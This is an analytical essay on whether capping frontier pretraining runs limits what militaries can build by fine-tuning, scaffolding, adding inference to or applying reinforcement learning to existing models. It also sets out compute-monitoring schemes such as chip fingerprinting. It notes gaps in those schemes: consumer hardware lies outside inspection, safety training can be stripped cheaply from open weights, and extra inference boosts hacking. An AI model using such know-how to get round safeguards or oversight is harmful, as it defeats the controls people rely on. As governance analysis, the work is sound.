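# Does limiting frontier pretraining still limit what militaries can build from AI models?

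## The claim that controlling the largest training runs limits military AI

A pretraining limit is any measure that stops or delays the largest AI training runs. Export controls on chips, licences, legal thresholds on computing power, and a pause that companies agree among themselves can all have that effect. These measures affect the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Militaries and their contractors mostly adapt models that companies have already built. Whether limiting the companies also limits militaries therefore depends largely on how much adaptation can add to a model's capabilities. Some proposals for governing AI assume the cap claim, which holds that a military derivative can do hardly anything its base model could not, so limiting base models also limits their derivatives.

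### From raw text to a working system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program repeatedly adjusts to improve the model's outputs. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, which produces the base model. The base model's pretraining loss is its average error in predicting text it has not seen, and researchers have found that this loss falls along a smooth curve as the training computation grows. These curves, known as scaling laws, are a large part of why companies keep paying for bigger runs.

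All training after that point is post-training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as military manuals or good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers then add tools and scaffolding, which are software around the model that lets it search, run code, keep notes and retry without changing its weights.

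Pretraining usually takes far more compute than fine-tuning. The compute used in a run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the frontier runs of its time at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of those years, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would keep 5,000 A100s busy for more than ten weeks, and it would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below full speed. By Heim and Koessler's count, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice its pretraining compute. A company that had used 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a base model would therefore typically use about 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune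 it.

An outsider can modify a model with far less computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a team that removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with $200 and a single graphics processor. Scaffolding needs no training computation. It uses inference compute, the computation used to run a model, and one copy of a large model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips.

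The 1% figure is out of date, at least for the leading labs. When Heim and Koessler wrote, developers mostly used RL to improve a chatbot's answers based on human ratings. Developers have since used it on a much larger scale to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress on three of four capability metrics has sped up because of reasoning models. For a contractor who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few thousand documents, 1% may still be too high.

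### Why governments reach for pretraining

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating computing power because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them, an inspector can count them, and a regulator can work out from their number and speed how large a training run they would support.

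Big clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Amazon had announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Few firms can supply the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Cost also limits the number of buyers. Sastry and colleagues estimated that enough cloud computing for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. Controls on data-centre AI chips would barely affect ordinary computing, since those chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

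A year earlier, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had described how one government might check another's training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The chip's owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors could compare the fingerprints with those records. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

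Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used a share *b* of an owner's chips and the inspectors sample *s* of them, the chance of detecting the run is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*s*, provided every chip used in the run holds a fingerprint. A 90% chance of detection takes eleven samples if the run used a fifth of the chips, but about 2,300 if it used one in a thousand. A fine-tune on gaming hardware would never enter the sample, because Shavit deliberately left consumer devices out of the scheme.

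Regulators could instead restrict what people do with models after training. Sastry and colleagues expect some regulation of this kind but doubt it can prevent the worst harms. A copy of a model can run on so little hardware that no one notices, and thieves or foreign governments who steal the weights will not follow rules on their use. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues prefer to intervene before the model exists.

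### The argument and its three premises

Laid out in full, the cap claim needs three premises.

1. Small gains: a derivative gains little over its base.
2. Visible runs: strong bases come only from training runs large enough to see and control.
3. Containment: strong bases do not reach militaries by release, theft or copying.

If the small-gains premise fails, a military can start from a modest base model and improve it past the limit. If someone can train a strong base model undetected, the limit does not constrain them. A failure of containment, by contrast, need not be total. If a military obtained every model that exists today and all further large runs then stopped, it still could not adapt a stronger model that nobody had trained.

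Most of the evidence concerns small gains. For tools and scaffolding, researchers have estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, called the compute-equivalent gain. They disagree more about RL, which may give a model new abilities or make it reliably show abilities it already had. The jump from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o3 is hard to explain if post-training adds little. Two fine-tuning projects come closer to military use. EdgeRunner 20B is a small open model that a company tuned for US military tasks, and OpenAI tried to make its own open model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as it could.

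China is the main test of containment. Chinese military researchers have distilled American models, a form of copying, and the Chinese military has bought systems built on DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of commercial models. These purchases matter for the common argument that chip controls slow the Chinese military by slowing Chinese labs.

Demand for models that a military can alter also exists outside China. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several reasons why the Pentagon might want open-weight models. The Pentagon could retune them with government data as conditions change and run them on its own machines. It could also hire a new contractor to maintain a system without needing the original developer's permission. Once a developer publishes a strong model's weights, it is too late to keep that model from militaries.

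Drones and dogfighting software challenge the premise that military AI depends on large, visible training runs. If a weapon works well with a small specialised model, controls on large runs do not limit it. Laws that count computing done after pretraining are also relevant to this premise, because a regulator who counts only pretraining may miss much of the work that makes a model strong.

### A ceiling, a gap, or a single task

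People who say that a pretraining limit "limits" military AI can mean quite different things by it.

The claim may refer to a limit on absolute capability. If the best existing base model cannot plan an air campaign unaided, and no model derived from it ever will, then halting larger training runs prevents any military from getting that ability.

People who make this claim may mean that militaries are limited relative to the frontier. An army that adapts a base model two years behind the best one ends up with a system roughly two years behind what the leading labs can build with the same methods. That system may improve every month and still not catch up.

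Or they may mean that no amount of tuning will make a small base model as good as a frontier model at one specific task, such as translating intercepted radio traffic.

The absolute limit can fail while the relative one holds. If every army adopted a better scaffolding technique, all of them could do more, but their ranking would stay the same. A small model that matches the frontier at translation breaks the limit on that task, though the army that owns it may remain behind in everything else. A government worried about losing its lead over a rival needs the relative limit, but that limit doesn't help someone who wants to keep a particular ability off every battlefield.

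### What its proponents granted at the time

Compute-governance writers in 2023 and 2024 qualified the claim that controlling the largest training runs limits military AI.

Shavit said that the monitoring scheme depends on large-scale training remaining necessary for the most advanced models, and that people in the field disagreed sharply about whether it would. He granted that small models, or fine-tuned versions of large ones, can do serious harm, and gave vision models for terrorist drones as the example. He also granted that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, and that much less compute is often enough to produce any one narrow ability. That last concession gives up the claim that controlling the largest runs limits what AI can do on each specific task. Shavit instead defended the claim that new general abilities,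 which society has had the least time to prepare for, tend to appear first in the largest runs.

Sastry and colleagues went further, giving specialised military AI as an example of a small-scale use of computing that probably needs some other form of governance. They note that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding model, surpassed human performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. They also accept that changes made after training that take little computing can produce dangerous abilities.

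For general-purpose models, they chose the relative version because a fixed limit on computing power restricts ability less each year, as better algorithms and cheaper chips make any given level of ability easier to reach. But as long as more computing power keeps increasing ability, the best models will come from a small number of actors whom governments can regulate.

Heim and Koessler come closest to stating the cap claim. They expected post-training to keep improving gradually, but thought it unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of scaling and match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They add that some enhancements work better on larger models, which would widen the gap between strong and weak base models. They also distinguish absolute from relative capability. Post-training can raise a model's absolute capability, but is less likely to change much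 how it compares with far larger models.

The same paper acknowledges that post-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. That counts as "little" compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude. But training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so a 5-fold gain equals roughly 14 months of growth and a 20-fold gain about 26 months. That is enough for a military whose starting model is a year behind the frontier to reach the level of today's best base models, although the labs can apply the same methods to those models and pull ahead again.

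Heim and Koessler still advised regulators to count pretraining compute alone, for three reasons. First, the known scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, not to compute used later. Second, fine-tuning was too small a share of total compute to matter. Third, developers fine-tune the same base model so many times that measuring every version would be infeasible. The second reason held only while post-training used little compute, and reasoning models have weakened it. Heim and Koessler wrote that pretraining might become less crucial to a model's final capabilities, though they expected any such shift to be gradual. They also wanted regulators to set thresholds with the finished, enhanced system in mind, and suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten for post-training methods not yet invented.

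Some researchers disagreed even then. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued that anyone with downloaded weights can add capabilities without paying for pretraining, and that the cost of doing so was falling fast. One method, low-rank adaptation, had cut the number of parameters that needed training in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, with about the same results. Adding a second technique reduced the memory requirement 15-fold. Developers could also merge several fine-tuned models into one that was more capable than any of them.

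Chan and colleagues worried mainly about small non-state groups. They used chemical attacks as their example, while admitting that the models of 2023 did not seem to help much with them. Their concern was absolute capability, meaning which abilities new groups would gain. When they discussed groups pooling their computers to train a model together, they said the danger did not depend on the model advancing the frontier much. Their dispute with Heim and Koessler is therefore narrower than it looks, because someone could accept everything Chan and colleagues wrote and still believe in the relative limit.

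### The claim in late 2026

The closest recent statement of the small-gains premise is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the many techniques of modern AI are "mostly harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining. On that basis, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, set partly in terms of pretraining loss (perplexity is another way of expressing it), and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specified milestone.

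The proposal concerns the pace of AI developers, so applying it to armies requires a further inference. Pachocki's word "harnessing" is also too loose to establish the cap claim. His description would still be accurate if a base model held a great deal that nobody had yet harnessed, and post-training might then go on producing large gains from the same base for years.

The replies came within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the matching curve for the company. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and pointed out that loss does not depend on RL, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged that a limit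 on loss would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing AI development. They also noted that Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems.

Kaplan's article also raised doubts about the visible-runs premise. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including RL, and that many had used considerably less. Plans for international agreements tend to assume that dangerous models need clusters big enough to monitor, and backslashN feared that this assumption was close to failing or had already failed. Another user replied that the disclosure covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, which leaves open that the strongest ones used more.

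That correction matters, but it strengthens the claim less than one might hope. In 2024, 10^26 FLOP was the upper edge of the frontier, and Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of that size would cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental. By 2026, a run no larger than that could produce a model that advanced the frontier, at least for a lab with Anthropic's methods. Any large defence ministry could afford that, but getting the chips and the know-how would be harder.

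## Tools, scaffolding and extra inference: gains measured in training compute

To test the small-gains premise, researchers need a common unit for comparing very different improvements. A browser may raise a model's score on one test by ten points, and a better prompt may raise its score on another by five, but those figures don't show how much pretraining either change replaces. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain as that unit.

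They sorted enhancements into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the model's input text, for instance by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. In solution choice, the model writes many answers and a separate procedure picks one to submit. Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning.

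### Measuring the gain

The calculation starts by measuring the benchmark score of a model trained with compute *C*, with and without the enhancement. The next step is to estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced score. The gain is *C′*/*C*. Strictly, every model in the comparison should be compute-optimal, meaning that no training run using less compute would have reached the same score.

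Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the gain is at least 20. Where they found no such pair, they sometimes fitted a curve to the scores of several plain models and read *C′* off it.

Toolformer is a typical case. It is a version of GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On factual, arithmetic and date questions, Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

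Choosing the best of many solutions did at least as well on school mathematics. One team had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and fine-tuned a copy of the model to rate them, which took about 0.05% of the original training compute. A 6-billion-parameter model with the rater beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it, a gain equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much inference compute.

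Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that tries several actions, reflects on the failures and continues searching from the best ones. It needs no extra training. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 is commonly estimated to have used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. They estimate that LATS increased inference compute about 80-fold.

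Epoch AI, which collaborated on the paper, summarized the gains as worth 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost, a figure Heim and Koessler also used. A few techniques fall outside this estimate, such as fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific papers, which took about 10% of the pretraining compute.

These results are now dated, because the paper came out in December 2023, before the first reasoning models, and many of its examples use GPT-3 or PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

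### A limit of 10^25 FLOP, worked through

Suppose a treaty forbids pretraining runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an army obtains a model trained at the limit. An enhancement equivalent to five times the training compute would make the army's system perform on the relevant task like a plain model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 20-fold enhancement would make it perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. If a regulator wanted no system to outperform a plain 10^26 model, a possible 20-fold gain would require a limit of 5 × 10^24, so the tenfold safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested would be too small.

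All of this holds only for the task on which the gain was measured, whereas more pretraining tends to help with nearly every task. If the army uses Toolformer's set of tools for translation, the gain is a factor of about 1, so it still has the equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP model.

The published gains are probably also biased upward. Each is meant as a cautious estimate for its benchmark, but Davidson and colleagues kept the highest figure they found on each one, and inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it works best. Some of the larger comparison models were also poorly trained for their size, which made them easy to beat. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step, had a gain of about 9 on two mathematics benchmarks with PaLM. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from a better-trained family of models, the gain fell to between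 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, most of them less mathematical. The eighth gave no meaningful figure because the larger model without the technique did worse than the smaller one without it.

Multiplying the gains from separate enhancements does not reliably give their combined gain. On a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the cleaned scientific papers was equivalent to about 5 times the training compute, and adding a majority vote among many answers raised that only to 6 times. On university-level problems, the same vote raised the estimate from 67 to 2,400 times. Davidson and colleagues distrusted the fitted curve behind these numbers, which implied a gain of 1.2 million times on another benchmark, and they suspected that returns diminish as enhancements are added. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, later tried to turn the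 survey into a forecast. They concluded that there was too little data and that experiments on how enhancements combine would be needed.

Gains in some abilities cannot be measured in training compute. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware, and the resulting agent searched the web, wrote code for the equipment and synthesised several substances. A model that can only produce text cannot do that however long its developer trains it, so there is no *C′* to estimate. The absolute version of the cap claim fails here because the system built on the base model can do a task that the base model could not.

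### One model in several scaffolds

Since 2023, researchers have collected more direct evidence by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. Their results vary widely.

The largest effects come from older models. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and its public leaderboard lists many pairings of model and scaffold. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, appeared there with nine scaffolds and solved between 34% and 63% of the 500 problems, depending on the scaffold. Across all models with at least two scaffolds, the median spread was 15.6 points. Some of that is noise or unrecorded changes, since repeat entries of the same pairing differed by a median of 5.4 points.

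METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found almost no gain from specialised scaffolds when it tested newer models. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. The measure is a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

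METR compared one competent scaffold with another, so it did not measure how much either model would lose with no scaffold. The loss would surely be large, because a model that cannot run code cannot finish most programming tasks. But the comparison does suggest that a contractor who downloads a recent model and a free scaffold already gets most of the benefit of scaffolding for this kind of work.

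One explanation is that developers now train the old tricks into the model. In 2022 a user had to prompt a model to reason step by step, whereas a reasoning model does it unprompted. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a very uncertain central estimate that this change is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 10. In the one model family where Epoch AI could separate the causes, about half the gain came from the training and half from longer reasoning when the model is used. An army that starts from such a model already has the gain from training and can't add it again.

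That explanation does not fit every result. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. When Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, the gap for Opus grew to 28. These gaps may be inflated because the simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two. Starace had also switched off every model's reasoning mode, so the scaffolds with a planning step may have made up for some of the missing reasoning.

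Scaffolds also change how much inference a model uses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, switching scaffolds around the same model changed the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed success rates by at most 8 percentage points. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports a closer link between cost and success on a set of interactive puzzles. In each configuration, scaffolds with higher average costs also had higher average scores. Part of the apparent gain from scaffolding may therefore come from extra inference, although an agent that gets further in a puzzle also takes more turns, which raises its cost.

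### More inference for the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested extra inference in isolation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 the same simple scaffold and far more tokens than usual. They let the models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

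| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Score, one long attempt | Score, best of ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
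| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The figures are averages, and for the first two benchmarks the variation between models was about as large as the gain. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

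Ten attempts help more when somebody can tell which one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger inference budget added 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker gets that feedback from the attempt itself, because an exploit either works or fails. An intelligence analyst who asks a model whether a troop movement is a bluff may not learn for weeks whether the answer was right.

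Some of the clearest gains AISI has seen are also in hacking. One recent model's time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, AISI found that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance did not plateau, and the operator needed no special skill.

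Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for converting inference into training. Multiplying inference by ten is often worth multiplying pretraining compute by somewhere between three and ten. Taking a middle value, Ord writes the sum in orders of magnitude:

effective training compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × extra inference

Giving a 10^24 model 10,000 times the usual inference compute adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of effective training compute, so it performs roughly like a 10^27 model. This gain far exceeds any reasonable safety margin. Ord adds that many methods stop improving well before such multiples, and that the benefit is greatest where a solution can be checked or where people would need a long time to think. The rule can fail badly, as on HealthBench, where using 600 times as many tokens raised the score by only a third of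 a point.

### Paying at every use

A developer pays for pretraining once, and everyone who later gets the weights benefits. Whoever runs the model pays for inference on every task. Ord concludes that if new capabilities come mainly from inference, stolen or downloaded weights lose much of their value, because whoever obtains them still has to supply the chips.

An army with enough chips to answer 1,000 ordinary queries at once could handle only 12 if each needed a LATS-style search, which takes 80 times the inference. It could handle only 5 if each needed 100 solutions and a rater, which takes 200 times the inference. The returns also diminish, since AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. An army that can use only a twentieth of its rival's tokens per task is a little over four doublings behind, on top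 of any difference between the models.

This restricts some uses far more than others. Reading every message that a listening station intercepts takes millions of runs, which a multiplier of 80 could make impossible, while finding one way into an important network takes only a handful. Ord points out that users can spend 100,000 times the normal inference on a few chosen problems and the normal amount on the rest, which nobody can do with pretraining. A chip shortage therefore reduces the amount of AI work an army can do by more than it reduces the quality of the army's best single result.

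The type of pretraining limit also matters. Export controls on chips reduce a rival's capacity for inference as well as training, but a legal threshold on training compute or a pause agreed among labs does not restrict the chips that militaries use for inference. Inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, so inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would miss much of it.

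### When the frontier has the same tools

GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it. Defenders of the claim that capping frontier pretraining limits military AI can reply that the leading labs have every published scaffold too.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out the theory behind this reply. When training methods improve, every developer gets more performance from the same investment. Poorer developers can then reach a level that only rich ones could reach before (the "access effect"), and rich developers reach a new level (the "performance effect"). As long as investing more still improves performance, the biggest investor stays ahead. The paper is about cheaper training, but the same reasoning applies to any enhancement that everyone can copy. This reasoning supports only the relative version of the claim.

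AISI's cyber results mostly support the view that extra inference doesn't let a weaker model catch up with the frontier. At 2.5 million tokens, the weaker model had a time horizon of 40 minutes, and the frontier's was about 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, their horizons were 4 hours and 14 hours, so the frontier's went from three times as long to three and a half times. On the simulated corporate network, with 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8. Even if ten times the tokens had given GPT-4o the full 59% improvement, it would have completed only 2.7.

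Repeated attempts instead favour older models. On all five of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting their tokens among ten attempts, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse that way. The pattern is weak, because it rests on six models and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. Still, it means the frontier's advantage on a single attempt can overstate its advantage over an opponent who can try ten times.

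Scaffolds can also change how models rank, at least when the models are close in ability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of the same models ranges from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on a web-browsing test, though the lower figure is very imprecise. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) finds that the much older GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another, with each result based on 15 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that rankings mostly survive a change of scaffold, and argues that it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model past a much stronger one on a demanding test. That seems right for large gaps, but the scaffold could easily decide which model performs better when an army's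 model is only a few months older than a rival's.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge an exception to this reply. Where performance has a ceiling, the leader eventually can't improve much further and the others catch up. An army whose model already reads vehicle number plates almost perfectly gains little from a better one. Enhancements bring more tasks close to such ceilings, and the claim about relative performance stops mattering for those tasks.

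A bigger difficulty comes from the pretraining limit itself. In the theory, the leaders stay ahead because they keep spending more on training than anyone else. An agreed ceiling on pretraining stops them from doing so, while those behind can keep training until they reach it. After that, the leaders' advantage would have to come from better post-training, better scaffolds and more inference. More inference may not add much. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that, if inference can substitute for training, even exponentially growing inference budgets will meet similar diminishing returns. Export controls that bind only one side avoid this problem, because the other side's labs can keep training larger models.

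## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Reinforcement learning shifts much of the computation needed for repeated attempts from use to training. The developer runs the attempts once and adjusts the weights so that a single attempt later succeeds more often. Researchers agree that this works, but they dispute whether the trained model can solve anything its base model never could, and the small-gains premise depends heavily on the answer.

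### How the training works

The RL behind reasoning models relies on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether a piece of code passes its tests. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16. The checker gives attempt *i* a reward *r_i* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with its group:

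*A_i* = (*r_i* − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The result, *A_i*, is the attempt's advantage. The training program adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model would have to learn from problems it cannot yet solve to get past its limits, but it learns nothing from them with this method.

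### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a task 1% of the time on the first try (pass@1) has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). Training that raises pass@1 to 80% makes the model far more useful but may not add any new solutions.

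The same arithmetic determines whether RL can get started. If a model succeeds once in 100 tries, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a right answer to learn from, compared with only about one group in 12,500 if it succeeds once in 100,000 tries.

Researchers therefore compare base and trained models at large *k*. If the trained model leads at *k* = 1 but is level or behind at *k* = 256, RL has probably only made an ability the base model already had reliable.

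### The case for elicitation

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison across several families of open models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to a hard American school competition (AIME). They also tested programming and questions about images, mostly starting from models that already had some fine-tuning.

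With one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), the RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models caught up once *k* reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. In a separate run with a smaller model, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Training had concentrated the model's output on routes that already worked, and the model lost some rarer routes to other solutions.

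A model with 256 guesses will sometimes hit the right number by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, the reasoning in at least one attempt was correct throughout. The programming results follow the same pattern, and a program is extremely unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Later studies mostly reach the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that RL does not expand what a model can do, but its evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. Pass@64 for a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after RL, a difference of one problem out of 30.

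*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined a 4-billion-parameter base model with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model generated the text, except that the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 rose from 10.0% for the base model to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. Forcing the base model to begin every answer with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain.

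That looks like elicitation, since the base model wrote 96% of each solution. But the remaining 4% required knowing which choice to make and when, and the simple rules the team tried, such as inserting "Wait" at intervals, did not reproduce the benefit.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter article from Interconnects, argues that post-training can teach a model new skills but is far more efficient at drawing out existing ones. It compares post-training to the way a Formula 1 team keeps one chassis and engine all season and gains speed from aerodynamics. Its example is an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged.

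### Problems the base never solved

The best-known reply was ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than was usual in 2025 and reported that it found solutions the starting model never had. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these new solutions appeared on tasks where the starting model did badly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

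In *MATH-Beyond*, outside researchers Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) then tested ProRL's released models on more ordinary material, school-level competition problems that small open models had failed 1,024 times in a row. ProRL's starting model had failed 115 of these problems. With 1,024 tries at each, ProRL's first release solved 9 of the 115, and a second release with more training solved 11. Another model, Skywork-OR1, whose training encouraged more varied attempts, solved 21 of the 99 that its own starting model had failed.

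A few of those successes may be luck. If the starting model solves a problem once in 2,000 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts, and a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024 even with no further training. So longer RL added only a little on familiar mathematics.

Distillation did far better. Two Qwen3 models trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models had failed to solve. They had different bases and training, so the comparison is loose, but Yue and colleagues also found that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve. Small models can evidently learn to solve such problems, but plain RL fails because the model never produces a correct answer to reinforce.

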